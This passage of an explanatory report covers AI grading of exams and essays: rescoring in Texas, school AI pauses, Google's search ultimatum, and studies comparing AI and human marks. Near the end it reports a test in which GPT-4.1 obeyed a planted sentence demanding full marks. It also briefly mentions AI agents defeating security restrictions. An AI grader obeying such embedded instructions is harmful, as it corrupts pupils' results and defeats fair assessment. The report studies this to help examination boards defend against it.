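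Requests to rescore reading answers have since grown sharply, from 21,620 in 2025 to 64,489 in spring 2026, according to Menchaca (2026) in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*. The state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about 21 per cent of the requests. The 2025 rate was 28 per cent by late July, when reviews were still under way. One would expect the rate to fall if districts had sent the most promising cases first and then added weaker ones. Menchaca's total for 2024 is only 2,758, lower than the 4,600 answers that Dallas alone says it submitted, so the earlier figures may not measure the same thing.

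People had given the original mark for 42 per cent of the scores raised in 2026, though they had supplied only 28 per cent of final scores in 2024. If that share was similar in 2026, human-marked answers were nearly twice as likely as machine-marked ones to have their scores raised. Human marking would therefore not have spared thousands of pupils the need for a second opinion, although the figures do not prove that people mark worse, because they receive many of the hardest answers and schools choose what to challenge. For most of these pupils, an easy appeal probably matters more than who marked the essay first.

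Small changes in marks can have large consequences for schools too. Rescoring raised results at 38 schools in Arlington, and some schools' ratings rose from F to D. Michelle Rinehart, the superintendent in Alpine, complained that the state's rating system treats scores as exact. Having people mark every essay would not fix that problem.

### Rescoring near a boundary

Texas began automatic rescoring of essays by pupils one point short of the next performance level before state law required it. House Bill 8 requires rescoring by hand from the 2027–28 school year, but the state started with high school English tests in December 2025, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. The agency's data format for the 2026 tests in grades 3 to 8 also has a new field for automatic rescores, which suggests that younger pupils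 are now covered.

Re-marking essays when a pupil's total is close to a boundary is sensible, because a one-point error can change the pupil's level only in those cases. It also helps families who would never have risked the fee for a second marking. Districts receive both the original and the new essay score, so researchers with access to both could measure how often a second marking changes the result, without the bias of schools choosing the cases.

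The rule favours pupils because it triggers a review for those just below a boundary but not for those just above it. That is defensible if wrongly failing a pupil does more harm than wrongly passing one. But it may raise the share of pupils reaching each level, which would make comparisons with earlier years harder.

A bigger weakness is that boundary rescoring is designed to catch small errors and can miss large ones. A pupil who lost six points to a fault like the one in Massachusetts would probably fall too far below the boundary to be rescored. Steve Beatty, president of New Jersey's largest teachers' union, proposes that a person check the writing of any pupil who fails a machine-marked section. This would catch a large error that caused a fail, but not one that only lowered a passing pupil's grade.

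### The September 2026 corrections

In September 2026 Texas raised the reading scores of about 27,200 pupils. The scoring engine had not marked any of the answers involved, The Texas Tribune reported. They were "text entry" responses, in which a pupil types a number, a word or a short phrase. Content experts had found answers that did not fit the original marking rules but still deserved credit. An agency spokesperson gave the example of a pupil who typed "ferst" where the correct answer was "first".

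The corrections affected about 1.7 per cent of more than 1.6 million tests, compared with 0.2 per cent of essays in the Massachusetts fault, although the individual errors were probably much smaller. People worry least about marking that matches a typed word to a list of accepted answers, and Ofqual does not count such marking as AI. A law that required a person to approve only the marks of AI graders could therefore have missed all these errors.

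The state found the errors in its annual review and corrected them without waiting for appeals, which raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts. But the agency had published preliminary ratings three weeks earlier, on 14 August. Those ratings gave Central Middle School in Galveston a D, and the review then raised its score by six points to 75. The experts could have spared the school that D by looking at the unexpected answers before the ratings came out.

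## The case for a pause, and whether schools can switch AI off

Texas could correct those scores because it still had the answers on file, but nobody can go back and correct a year in which a nine-year-old let a chatbot do the thinking. Supporters of a pause want pupils to stop using AI at school until somebody has shown that it meets set conditions. They do not believe that inspection or a human veto can protect children in the meantime.

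### Why supporters want to stop first

Fairplay, a group led by Josh Golin, wants schools to keep generative AI out of pre-kindergarten through high school classrooms for five years. More than 260 groups and individuals have backed the call, according to ParentMap's *The Push to Hit Pause on AI in Schools* (2026). "We don't want kids to be guinea pigs," says David Monahan, Fairplay's campaign director.

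A veto does little for a pupil who is talking to an AI tutor. A mark can wait until a person has accepted it, but a tutor's reply reaches the pupil within seconds, and a teacher with thirty pupils can read only some of the transcripts afterwards. Inspectors could catch bad tutors before schools use them, but inspectors are scarce and still have to work out some of their methods. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, quotes Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies how technology affects families. Jones hopes the new moratoriums will produce ideas for safe school products and says that at present "we're just not even close".

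Schools also struggle to vet products that keep changing. In August 2026 Google opened its Gemini chatbot to pupils of all ages in Google Classroom, the software many schools use to set and collect work. The change applied in districts that had already given pupils some access to Gemini. Jiang (2026), in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*, reports that those districts had to decide almost at once whether to block it. Google says it announced the change in June and that administrators can turn Gemini off at any time, but one Ohio principal learned of the change from a news story. In Colorado, the Boulder Valley district blocked ChatGPT over two new or pending features, an adult mode and a group chat that staff could not monitor, according to Axios' *BVSD blocks ChatGPT over new safety concerns* (2026). Under a pause, companies would need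 permission before adding such features, so protecting pupils would not depend on an administrator noticing an announcement.

Fairplay would allow a product that meets five conditions. It must improve learning without doing pupils' thinking for them or getting in the way of human relationships. It must be absolutely safe, including for privacy and mental health. Pupils must not use it to cheat. Its makers must give enough weight to privacy, civil rights, ethics, justice and the climate. It must never replace teachers, especially for pupils who are neurodivergent, at risk or poor.

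Taken literally, these conditions would make the pause permanent. No product is absolutely safe, and no maker can promise that pupils will never cheat with it. The condition on learning is reasonable, but testing it would require comparing pupils who use the product with pupils who don't, and a complete pause would forbid that. A workable pause would therefore need supervised trials, standards that a good product could meet, and an outside inspector to judge the results. It would then look much like compulsory inspection, with a strict rule that nobody outside the trials uses the product before it passes.

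Five years is also a large part of a childhood. A pupil who was ten when the pause began would be fifteen when it ended. A later section covers the evidence on how much learning that pupil would lose.

Critics worry most about pupils who can't follow a lesson without software. Klein notes that some translation and read-aloud tools now use generative AI. Janice Jackson, who used to run Chicago's public schools, told Axios in *AI backlash comes to the classroom* that technology has many benefits for pupils with special needs and those learning English, and that "we shouldn't throw that out."

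Exemptions answer part of this objection. Utah restricted pupils' use of AI by law in spring 2026, and New York City followed with a moratorium in September. According to Brookings' *3 reasons why ‘going slow to go fast’ is the right approach* (2026), both exempt assistive technology for pupils with learning differences and support for multilingual learners. But exemptions tend to depend on how a pupil is classified. A twelve-year-old who reads like an eight-year-old and has no diagnosis may not qualify, even if she needs a read-aloud tool as much as a classmate who qualifies.

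Fairplay and its critics are worried about the same pupils. Fairplay fears that these pupils will get less of a teacher's time if their school has a chatbot, while critics fear that they will get no help at all without one. The effect of a pause depends on what other help the school provides. A pause would do little harm to a newly arrived pupil whose class has a bilingual assistant every day. But if the assistant comes only on Tuesdays, a translation tool may be the pupil's only help on the other four days.

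### What New York, Los Angeles and Florida decided

On 1 September 2026 New York City announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools that pupils use themselves. It covers pupils from 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds, to eighth grade, when they are 13 or 14. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* reports that it affects about 600,000 pupils, roughly two-thirds of the district. Education Week reports that high school pupils may use AI in some circumstances, partly to become familiar with it. Brookings says the exemptions also cover computer science and career courses, and lists the roughly 6,500 public comments on the city's draft AI guidance among the reasons for the moratorium.

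Los Angeles went further the next day, blocking generative AI for pupils of every age on district devices for the school year. The block affects an estimated 378,000 pupils, according to the public broadcaster LAist (Dale, 2026). Previously, pupils aged 13 and over could use AI under supervision after a lesson on digital citizenship. A web filter called Lightspeed now stops Chromebooks from opening any site or app it categorises as an AI tool, and a similar program covers tablets. The block also applies when pupils sign in to their district profile on a personal device. Otherwise, nothing prevents them from using AI on their own phones, even for schoolwork.

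An adaptive maths program that generates no text seems to fall outside the Los Angeles restriction. But if Lightspeed has labelled it an AI tool, pupils cannot open it, so the filter's categories partly determine what the ban covers.

*Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission* (Saunders, 2026) reports that the state's Board of Education approved an opt-in rule in September. Parents must give permission before pupils in public schools, including publicly funded but independently run charter schools, interact directly with AI teaching tools. Schools can still use a tool with every child whose parents agree, so the rule is not a pause. It may also be awkward to run. If 21 families in a class of 30 give permission, the teacher needs another activity for the other nine pupils. Some of them may be the weak readers the tool was meant to help, since their parents may also find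 the school's letters hard to read. Parents also usually know even less than the school about whether an AI tutor works.

The rules restrict teachers less than pupils. New York and Utah let teachers use AI for many professional purposes, and Los Angeles staff can still open the Google search chatbot that the district has disabled for pupils. That makes sense for tutoring, because an adult is more likely than a child to recognise a bad explanation. But restricting pupils' tools does not by itself stop a teacher from pasting essays into a chatbot and copying down the marks, so New York needed a separate ban on AI grading. Fairplay's proposal covers generative AI, so it might not cover the Texas scoring engine, which predicts scores and writes no text.

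### Who holds the switch

A pause works only if somebody can turn the software off. The provider can do so for every customer at once, and sometimes a provider's troubles force an unplanned stop. Los Angeles shelved its AllHere chatbot in June 2024, three months after launch, when the company had laid off more than half its staff, according to LAist's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals*.

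Providers also choose whether AI is on or off by default. Microsoft's Copilot is off for school pupils, and an administrator has to turn it on for those aged 13 or over. In the districts covered by Google's August change, pupils got the chatbot unless somebody acted. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, told Jiang that the change "defaults to adoption rather than permission".

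A district usually has the most useful switch, because it controls pupils' accounts and devices. The Los Angeles administration used its switch without a school board vote, and its announcement surprised board members. One of them, Nick Melvoin, thought few parents knew about the new rules. Acting quickly helps in an emergency, but a teacher who has not heard about a block may discover it when a lesson fails. Jones would prefer schools or communities to decide, since views on technology differ within a large district. A school can decide only if the district lets it change the settings.

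Teachers have the least control over AI. They can close an AI tutor for a lesson, but they cannot remove an AI summary from a search page. California's lawmakers dropped a plan to guarantee teachers an easy way to switch AI off.

Victor Lee, a professor of education at Stanford, told Klein that it may be impossible to turn off generative AI across whole schools because so many ordinary products now contain it. Kelly Clancy, the New York campaigner, calls that "a lazy argument" for giving up on a ban. Both have a point. Lee thinks districts mostly use "ban" to mean blocking chatbots and tools that write essays or solve maths problems. They can do that while still debating the design suggestions in PowerPoint.

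### Google's ultimatum over search

Google search gives pupils AI in two forms. AI Overview places a generated summary above the ordinary results, and AI Mode is a chatbot in a separate tab. The Los Angeles school district disabled AI Mode for pupils at the start of the school year. Google provided no way to turn off the summaries, so the district told pupils not to interact with them. That is hard to do because the summary comes first on the page. Common Sense Media had given both features its worst rating for children, although Google told Education Week (2026) that it could not replicate many of the results.

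On 3 November Google said it would switch off Gemini and search for school pupils until administrators turned them on. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Google will cut off search access for students at schools* that schools refusing the AI tools would also lose search. The change takes effect early in 2027, according to Slashdot's *Google Will Turn Off Search For Schools That Reject AI* (2026).

Making "off" the default was a real concession, and it came two months after the New York and Los Angeles bans. Clancy had argued that restrictions can push companies to change their products, and this seems to be an example. But schools that choose "off" lose Google's search, which makes that option hard to choose. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, accused Google of using a monopoly "to coerce schools into adopting AI". Golin urged schools to give up Google's search along with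 its AI. In Google's defence, a company does not normally have to maintain an old version of a product for customers who dislike the new one, and Google says AI is now an integral part of search. But hundreds of Google's own employees signed a petition asking it to let schools turn off the AI features and keep search, according to Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey (2026), in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI*.

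Los Angeles then found a way to keep search but hide its AI summaries from pupils. Campaigners spoke at a meeting of the school board's AI committee on Friday 13 November, and by Monday the summaries had disappeared from district devices. Ortutay and colleagues think the district probably used another company's software. Fairfax County in Virginia has developed a plug-in that does the same. These tools work without Google's cooperation, but a redesign of the results page could break them, and they would be useless if Google cut off search.

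A district can refuse an AI feature only if it can manage without whatever else the company would withdraw with it. Jack Kelanic, the chief information officer in Los Angeles, says the district could change its default search engine "literally overnight". That threat is credible because pupils can search elsewhere. Google Classroom would be much harder to leave because teachers keep assignments there, and Chromebooks would be hard to replace quickly. About 80 per cent of American classrooms use Chromebooks, according to a lawsuit against Google.

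Parents from eight states filed that lawsuit in a federal court in Texas on 1 December. *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that they want an order removing Gemini from Google's education products and are not seeking damages. Google said it would review the claims. Keierleber reports that in the same week 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate the company. The order the parents want would take the decision away from districts as well as Google, because districts that wanted Gemini would lose it too. A narrower order requiring Google to offer search without AI would leave the choice with schools.

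An examination board can become dependent on a supplier in the same way. If one company scans the scripts, runs the grader and sends out the results as a single service, the board may be unable to stop the grader without losing its scans. A contractual right to leave the supplier is little help three weeks before results day. The EU's AI Act requires a way to interrupt the grader but does not guarantee that the services around it will keep working.

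### California's "kill switch"

California has been considering an off switch for AI, though not for school software. Governor Gavin Newsom signed executive order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026, citing recent incidents in which AI agents had defeated security restrictions. The order concerns frontier models, the most powerful general models from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The order told two state agencies to study whether the law should require developers to install a shutdown mechanism, with independent evaluators testing that it works, and to recommend changes by 16 November. The order itself does not require any developer to install one, as THE Journal's *More Oversight* (2026) explains. The independent evaluators might also work inside the developers' laboratories. California had passed separate laws on AI auditors earlier that month, which a later section covers.

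An emergency shutdown could still affect schools, because some AI tutors and graders run on these models. The tutors would stop replying and the graders would stop marking, even if they had been working properly, and school officials would have no say in the decision. A board that uses such a grader therefore needs a plan in case someone else shuts it down.

### A halt in the middle of marking

Suppose Leila's examination board has 40,000 history essays to mark. Scans arrive at 2,000 a day for 20 working days, and the AI grader marks them the same day. After the sixth day, the provider updates the model. On the tenth, a senior examiner notices that essays with long quotations are getting low marks, and the board stops the grader that evening. The board has 12,000 marks from before the update, 8,000 from after it and 20,000 essays still to mark. It must settle every result within 15 working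 days.

The first 12,000 marks can stand for now, because the update probably caused the fault. Examiners should still re-mark a few hundred of those essays without seeing the machine's marks, including plenty with long quotations, in case the fault is older. The board should withhold all 8,000 later marks, including Leila's 14. Somebody noticed the fault in essays with long quotations, but the update may have changed other marks too, so re-marking only those essays, though quicker, could miss errors.

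Examiners now have 28,000 essays to mark. If the board has 40 examiners on call and each marks 30 essays a day, they will need more than 23 working days, over a week too long. If the provider can restore the old version, and it passes a test on scripts with agreed marks, the grader can mark the 20,000 unmarked essays. The examiners then need only seven days for the other 8,000. The board's contract should therefore require the provider to keep the previous version available, though a provider that builds on another company's model may be unable to promise this.

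The board can separate the 12,000 marks from the 8,000 only if it recorded the model version with each mark, or if the provider tells it exactly when the update happened. Otherwise it would have to distrust all 20,000 machine marks, and examiners would have 40,000 essays to mark, which is 33 days of work. Besides the records an auditor would want, the board needs a list of the essays that were part-way through marking when the grader stopped. Without that list, some essays could get two marks and others none.

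Pupils marked by people may also fare differently from those marked by the machine. Suppose examiners re-mark a sample of the first 12,000 essays and give one mark more on average than the machine did. A pupil with 15 from the machine might have got 16 from an examiner, and 16 is what Leila needs for her university place. If there is time, the board could have examiners re-mark the machine-marked essays just below each grade boundary. This would be fairer than adding a mark to all 12,000, because some pupils would not deserve it.

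The board has not yet issued any results. If the same fault had affected an earlier session, some pupils would already have the wrong grades, and universities might have rejected them. The board can easily raise a grade, though the correction may come too late for a university place. Lowering a grade is harder to justify when a pupil has already accepted a place that depended on it. The board should decide whether it will ever lower grades before it sees the corrections, because after that it will know which schools would lose from the decision.

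### What to arrange beforehand

The board should also decide who can stop the grader. If only the chief executive can, an examiner's warning might take two days to reach them. Each day of delay adds 2,000 suspect marks, which would take the 40 examiners more than a day and a half to redo. A mistaken stop does much less harm, because the grader can catch up on the delayed essays the next day. So a senior examiner should be able to stop it alone, but restarting it should require a second person's agreement and a passed test.

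Keeping examiners in reserve costs more than installing an off switch. To mark 28,000 essays in 15 days, the board would need 63 examiners, 23 more than it has. At a hypothetical retainer of $500 each, the extra examiners would cost $11,500. They would also have to train on that year's mark scheme before the season started, so that they could begin as soon as the grader stopped. After several years without a fault, the board would be tempted to save this money, which could leave too few people to do the marking even if the switch still worked.

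A rehearsal would reveal such gaps. Before exam season, the board could give its reserve examiners a batch of old scripts at a day's notice and ask staff to identify which model version produced each machine mark. A school district could turn off an AI tutor for a morning and see which pupils could no longer follow the lesson. Those pupils would need a person or another program in place before a longer shutdown.

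## How AI marks compare with human marks

Researchers usually judge AI marks by comparing them with the marks that people gave the same scripts. The result depends on which statistic they choose and how well people agree with one another. The quality of AI marks partly determines how many examiners a board should keep in reserve and whether they should read every script.

### Measuring agreement

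The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of scripts on which the machine and the examiner give the same mark. It depends heavily on the scale, because two markers will agree far more often on pass or fail than on a mark out of 100. If examiners pass 80 per cent of scripts, a machine that passes every script will agree with them 80 per cent of the time.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together, with 1 for a perfect relation and 0 for none. It doesn't show whether one marker is more generous than the other, so a machine that gave every script ten marks more than the examiner did would still have a correlation of 1.

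Quadratic weighted kappa, a standard figure in automated marking, allows for both chance and the size of each disagreement. It squares the gap between the two grades, so a script that is two grades out counts four times as much as a script that is one grade out. It then compares the total with what chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (Σ (i − j)² × O(i, j)) / (Σ (i − j)² × E(i, j))

Here O(i, j) is the number of scripts that the examiner graded i and the machine graded j. E(i, j) is the number expected if the two sets of grades were paired at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

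Suppose an examiner and a machine grade 100 scripts from 1 to 6, and the pass mark is 3.

| Examiner's grade | Scripts | Machine's grade | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

The machine is one grade out on 60 of the 100 scripts and exactly right on the rest, so the squared gaps add up to 60. Pairing the marks at random would give an average squared gap of 2.9, or a total of 290. Kappa is therefore 1 − 60/290, or 0.79, which is above the 0.7 that developers often treat as acceptable. The correlation is 0.95.

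The examiner fails 30 pupils and the machine fails only 10, so two-thirds of the pupils who should have failed now pass. The examiner gives 30 pupils one of the top grades, 5 or 6, while the machine gives 10 pupils a 5 and nobody a 6. Raising the machine's pass mark to 4 would not help, because it would fail 50 pupils, including 20 whom the examiner passed. The machine has given the same grade to weak scripts and adequate ones, so no pass mark can separate them.

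### Why agreement does not prove validity

A valid mark measures what the test is supposed to measure. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, point out that an AI could measure only the length of an essay and still produce highly reproducible results. If better writers in a year group also tend to write more, marks based on word count will match examiners' marks reasonably well until pupils learn to pad their essays.

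An AI grader judged by its agreement with human examiners also scores better if it copies their faults. If examiners undervalue essays written in a regional dialect, a grader that does the same will match their marks more closely than a fair one would.

Williamson distinguishes between graders meant to predict or replicate human marks and graders meant to complement or improve on them. A provider that promises an improvement should expect some disagreement with examiners, so it needs other evidence that its marks are better. It could check whether its marks predict pupils' later results better than examiners' marks do, or have senior examiners re-mark the disputed scripts blind.

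### University essays

Real graders also mark weak work too generously and strong work too harshly. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark 50 first-year bioscience essays with the rubric the original markers had used. The researchers chose the essays from a pool of 450 to cover a wide range of marks. Each essay already had a mark from one academic.

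Press coverage in August focused on the finding that AI gives higher marks than people do. The human average was 66.1. The AI's average was higher in seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt, by up to 7.3 marks, and 3.6 marks lower in the eighth. The differences at the extremes matter more than the averages. The researchers estimate that the AI would give about 66 to an essay that a person marked at 50, and about 67 to one that a person marked at 80. At a British university, the human marks would be a lower second and a high first, while both AI marks would be upper seconds.

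Giving the models some human marks as context, with or without written feedback, helped only a little. William Kay concluded that AI cannot reliably match human marks on such work "even with extensive training of the LLM", according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans*. His conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because the researchers used ChatGPT through its ordinary website and did not retrain it.

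Human inconsistency probably explains part of the gap too. An essay that gets 80 from one person may have been marked generously, so a second person would give it less on average. If two people's marks correlate at 0.6, for example, the second mark would average about 74, which would account for nearly half of the 13-mark gap. The researchers had only one human mark per essay, so they could not tell how much of the gap came from the AI.

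OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* covers newer models and more essays. OpRaise is a research project led by the Cambridge psychologist Deborah Talmi. Its researchers had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 mark undergraduate psychology examinations from three British universities. Kay and colleagues put the sample at 761 essays. These are the results when OpRaise combined the three models' marks:

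| University | Same degree class as the human marker | Average gap, in marks out of 100 | Kappa | Correlation of rank order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

At Cambridge, agreement between AI and human marks, measured by kappa, was close to what OpRaise would expect between two human markers. Even so, more than a third of the essays got a different degree class, as did nearly two-thirds at Manchester Metropolitan. OpRaise could not say whether the difference between the universities came from the questions, the students or the way each university marks. A university therefore cannot rely on another's trial, even for the same subject and models.

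The AI marks were again too close to the middle, with 47 to 82 per cent of the spread of the human marks, depending on the model and the university. Some narrowing is desirable, because marking errors add to the spread of human marks. If two people's marks correlate at 0.6, a marker who made no errors would show about 77 per cent of the human spread. A spread of 82 per cent may therefore not be a fault, but 47 per cent is hard to justify. Rescaling the AI marks to widen their spread would not solve the problem, because the models also ranked the essays differently from the human markers.

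Talmi told the University of Cambridge (2026) that relying heavily on these models would produce grading that "underestimates brilliance". The models also gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. These features had almost no effect on the human marks.

The models were at least consistent when OpRaise had them re-mark 100 essays over five days. Gemini gave identical marks 99 per cent of the time, Claude 98 per cent and GPT-5.4 84 per cent. In *Bias Bytes Special Edition*, a blog post on a small test that included the later Claude Opus 4.7, Hedlund warns that chatbots do not give the same grade each time. Both may be right, since a teacher using a chatbot has less control over the prompt and settings than a research team.

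The models also agreed with one another more than with people, with a kappa above 0.74 for every pair of models. They tend to make the same mistakes, so a second model is a poor check on the first.

### Estonian school essays

Karjus and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about school essays. They had models from OpenAI and Google mark trial examination essays by 781 Estonian ninth-graders and 764 twelfth-graders. Two people had marked each essay out of 27. The models marked each of the rubric's nine criteria separately, without seeing any marked examples.

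On the ninth-grade essays, GPT-4o's scores differed from the mean of the two human scores by 2.7 points on average. OpenAI's o4-mini did about as well and was neither harsh nor generous overall. The twelfth-grade essays were harder to mark. GPT-4.1 was off by 5 points on average, nearly always because it was too generous, and telling it to be stricter made little difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better, with an average error of 3.4 points.

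Depending on the model, between 36 and 68 per cent of total scores fell within the human range, which contradicts Karjus and colleagues' conclusion that the models always stayed within it. The range is also wide, because its bottom is the sum of the lower human scores on each criterion and its top is the sum of the higher ones. If two markers both gave an essay 14 in total but disagreed by a point on six criteria, the range would run from 11 to 17. The researchers' claim that the models perform about as well as people is fair for some criteria, such as vocabulary, but too strong for twelfth-grade totals.

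For punctuation, spelling and formatting, an older statistical grader that counted features such as missing commas came closer to the human scores than the language models did, especially in the twelfth grade. This may be partly because it could give fractions of a point, which the language models could not.

### Leaving the doubtful answers to people

Texas already sends answers with low confidence values to human readers. In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025) tested other ways to decide which answers people should mark. They gave o4-mini scanned pages containing 13,616 answers from 296 students at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university.

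The AI's total marks followed the teaching assistants' closely, accounting for 91 per cent of the variation in the assistants' totals. The figure was lower for each of the six problems, at 61 to 85 per cent, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in a total. The AI was most reliable on written explanations and chemical equations. On a question that asked students to draw lines on a graph, it did worse than chance.

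The researchers' main filter keeps the AI's mark only if the mark is at least a set share of the available points. A person marks everything else.

| Share of points the AI must award | Answers left to the AI | Of these, marked too low | Too low by more than a quarter of a point | Marked too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 100% | 24% | 15% | 14% |
| Half | 47% | 11% | 6% | 25% |
| All | 27% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

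The researchers' "confidence filter" actually selects answers that the AI marked generously. It protects students from losing marks they deserve but leaves many undeserved marks in place, which students rarely complain about. In one case the AI gave full marks to an equation whose electrical charges did not balance.

Another filter predicts each student's result on each question from the student's apparent ability and the question's difficulty. If the AI's mark differs from the prediction by more than half the available points, a person marks the answer. For example, a person would mark an answer if the filter predicted 80 per cent of the points and the AI awarded 20 per cent. This method left 85 per cent of the answers to the AI and improved the totals. But the AI matched the human mark exactly on only 64 per cent of the answers it kept, the same as with no filter. The filter can easily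 miss a wrong mark that is close to its prediction.

The researchers estimated that marking would cost $1,225 if people marked about half the answers, compared with $2,250 if people marked them all. The estimate excludes the cost of scanning, which could use up much of the saving.

### Asking which essay is better

Language models may be worse at choosing a number than at recognising good work. In the Washington pilot that Tian and colleagues studied, one teacher found the AI's comments fairly accurate but its points inconsistent. No More Marking, the British company that Christodoulou and Wheadon help to run, had a similar experience when it asked models to mark each piece of writing. The company now shows the AI two pieces and asks which is better, so the AI cannot default to a middling mark. A statistical model turns thousands of these choices into a score for each piece, giving more credit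 for beating a strong piece than a weak one.

The first large trial involved 5,251 pupils aged 11 or 12 at 44 schools. No More Marking's *So, can AI assess writing?* reports that the AI agreed with 81 per cent of 3,640 human choices. In an earlier assessment, people had agreed with one another 87 per cent of the time. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes a later round of about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 secondary schools, in which the AI agreed with 83 per cent of 133,983 human choices. Christodoulou and Wheadon say two people usually agree about 85 per cent of the time.

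The AI's 83 per cent agreement is more usefully compared with the 85 per cent for two people than with Cambridge's 63 per cent, and by that measure the AI does nearly as well as a teacher. The Cambridge figure is a poor comparison because a coin toss would agree half the time when there are only two options. Agreement also depends on the pairs, since almost anyone can tell a brilliant essay from a very weak one.

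The company also has some evidence besides agreement with human marks. For 2,297 pupils in the first trial, scores correlated at 0.65 with those from the previous September, compared with 0.58 between two tests the year before. However, the earlier tests were further apart in time, which would tend to lower their correlation.

No More Marking says that all the very large disagreements between AI and human judges came from human mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button or being put off by bad handwriting. The company sells the system and reviewed the disagreements itself, so outside examiners should repeat the review. It also recommends that people make a tenth of the judgements, and its tests do not lead to credentials.

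### How far newer models change the picture

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since these studies, including OpRaise. The oldest model in the Estonian study dates from May 2024. Newer models may well read graphs and handwriting better, so these results don't establish a lasting limit on what AI can do.

A more capable model does not necessarily mark better. Under the two simplest prompts in Kay and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 narrowed the range of marks slightly more than the older GPT-4o did.

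### How well people agree

Human marking is an unreliable standard in subjects that rely on essays. In 2018, Ofqual estimated how likely candidates were to get the grade that senior examiners' marking would have produced. The probability ranged from 96 per cent in a mathematics qualification to 52 per cent in an English language and literature qualification.

In Estonia's school-leaving examination, two people mark each essay, and a third reads it if their scores differ by more than 30 per cent. Karjus and colleagues report that 5.5 per cent of 7,220 essays needed a third reader in 2023, and 8.5 per cent of 7,672 did in 2024. Of the 96 pupils who appealed in 2024, 60 per cent got a higher score, although pupils with good grounds are the most likely to appeal.

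Inconsistency among human examiners limits how closely any machine's marks can match theirs. If two examiners' marks correlate at 0.6, the marks of a machine that was always right would correlate at only about 0.77 with either examiner's. Researchers can raise that limit by averaging several examiners' marks for each script. With four examiners, the limit would be about 0.93, and examiner inconsistency would explain much less of a poor result.

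When AI and human marks differ, the AI is sometimes right. One ETH student wrote that a radioactive decay produced titanium (Ti) when the answer was thallium (Tl). The teaching assistant apparently misread the handwriting and gave full marks. The AI gave none, which counted against it because the researchers treated the assistants' marks as correct.

### Bias between groups of pupils

An AI grader can match human examiners well on average and still be unfair to some groups. Williamson cites studies in which AI marking worked better for some demographic groups than for others. In 2012 Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali compared human and machine scores on TOEFL and GRE essays by gender, ethnicity and country, and found them similar for most groups, with notable exceptions. They studied an older kind of scoring engine, and there is less evidence on today's language models.

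OpRaise's findings are concerning because, if a model gives higher marks for long sentences and a wide vocabulary, pupils still learning the language may lose marks in history or psychology for something the examination does not test. OpRaise suggests that universities check their duties under British equality law before adopting such a system.

Pulling marks towards the middle also affects groups differently. Suppose examiners give one group of pupils an average of 55 and another an average of 65, and an AI grader halves every essay's distance from 60. The averages become 57.5 and 62.5, so the grader seems to help the lower-scoring group. But a pupil in that group whose essay deserves 80 gets 70, and may lose a university place.

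Human markers have biases too. In No More Marking's first trial, some teachers accepted, after looking again, that a pupil's handwriting had misled them. A fair test of an AI grader would therefore compare how it and several examiners mark each group of pupils, using typed scripts without names.

### Scripts written to fool the grader

Older automated graders could be easy to trick. No More Marking describes one that rewarded a writer for repeating the same paragraph 37 times, because it scored largely on length.

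A different weakness of language models is that they may obey instructions in the text they are marking. Karjus and colleagues took 100 ninth-grade essays, added a sentence demanding full marks to each, and had GPT-4.1 mark them again. Scores rose by an average of 6.4 points out of 27, and every essay gained at least two. The researchers had given the model no protection against such instructions. A board could tell the model to ignore them and search scripts for them, and any person who read the essay would notice the added sentence.

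Pupils could also exploit an AI grader without writing anything suspicious, by using a style it marks highly. GPT-4.1 gave full marks to 19 of 20 essays it had written. Of 764 essays by pupils, one human marker gave full marks to seven and the other to two. No human marked the AI's essays, so they may have been very good. But if the model marks its own style too generously, schools could coach pupils to imitate it.

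Christodoulou and Wheadon say they have found no systematic way to game their company's AI judges. This is somewhat reassuring, but thousands of pupils with a university place at stake would try harder than they did.

### Good enough by what standard

The studies give a university good reason not to let the models they tested decide degree classes alone. They do not rule out AI marking for every task, because results varied so much between tasks, and systems trained on human-marked answers to a particular question can do better. Requiring a human decision on every grade would also leave some inconsistency, since a second examiner would change many grades.

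People in OpRaise's focus groups tolerated, and sometimes welcomed, differences between human markers, but were less willing to accept them from AI. Some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. AI marking that matched or exceeded human accuracy would not resolve that complaint, because the complaint is about whether a person has read the work.

Boards also have to decide which errors matter most. With the strictest filter at ETH, no student received too low a mark from the AI, but one answer in five received too high a mark. Such leniency may be kind in a course that everyone can pass, but when students compete for a fixed number of places, an undeserved mark for one can keep another out.

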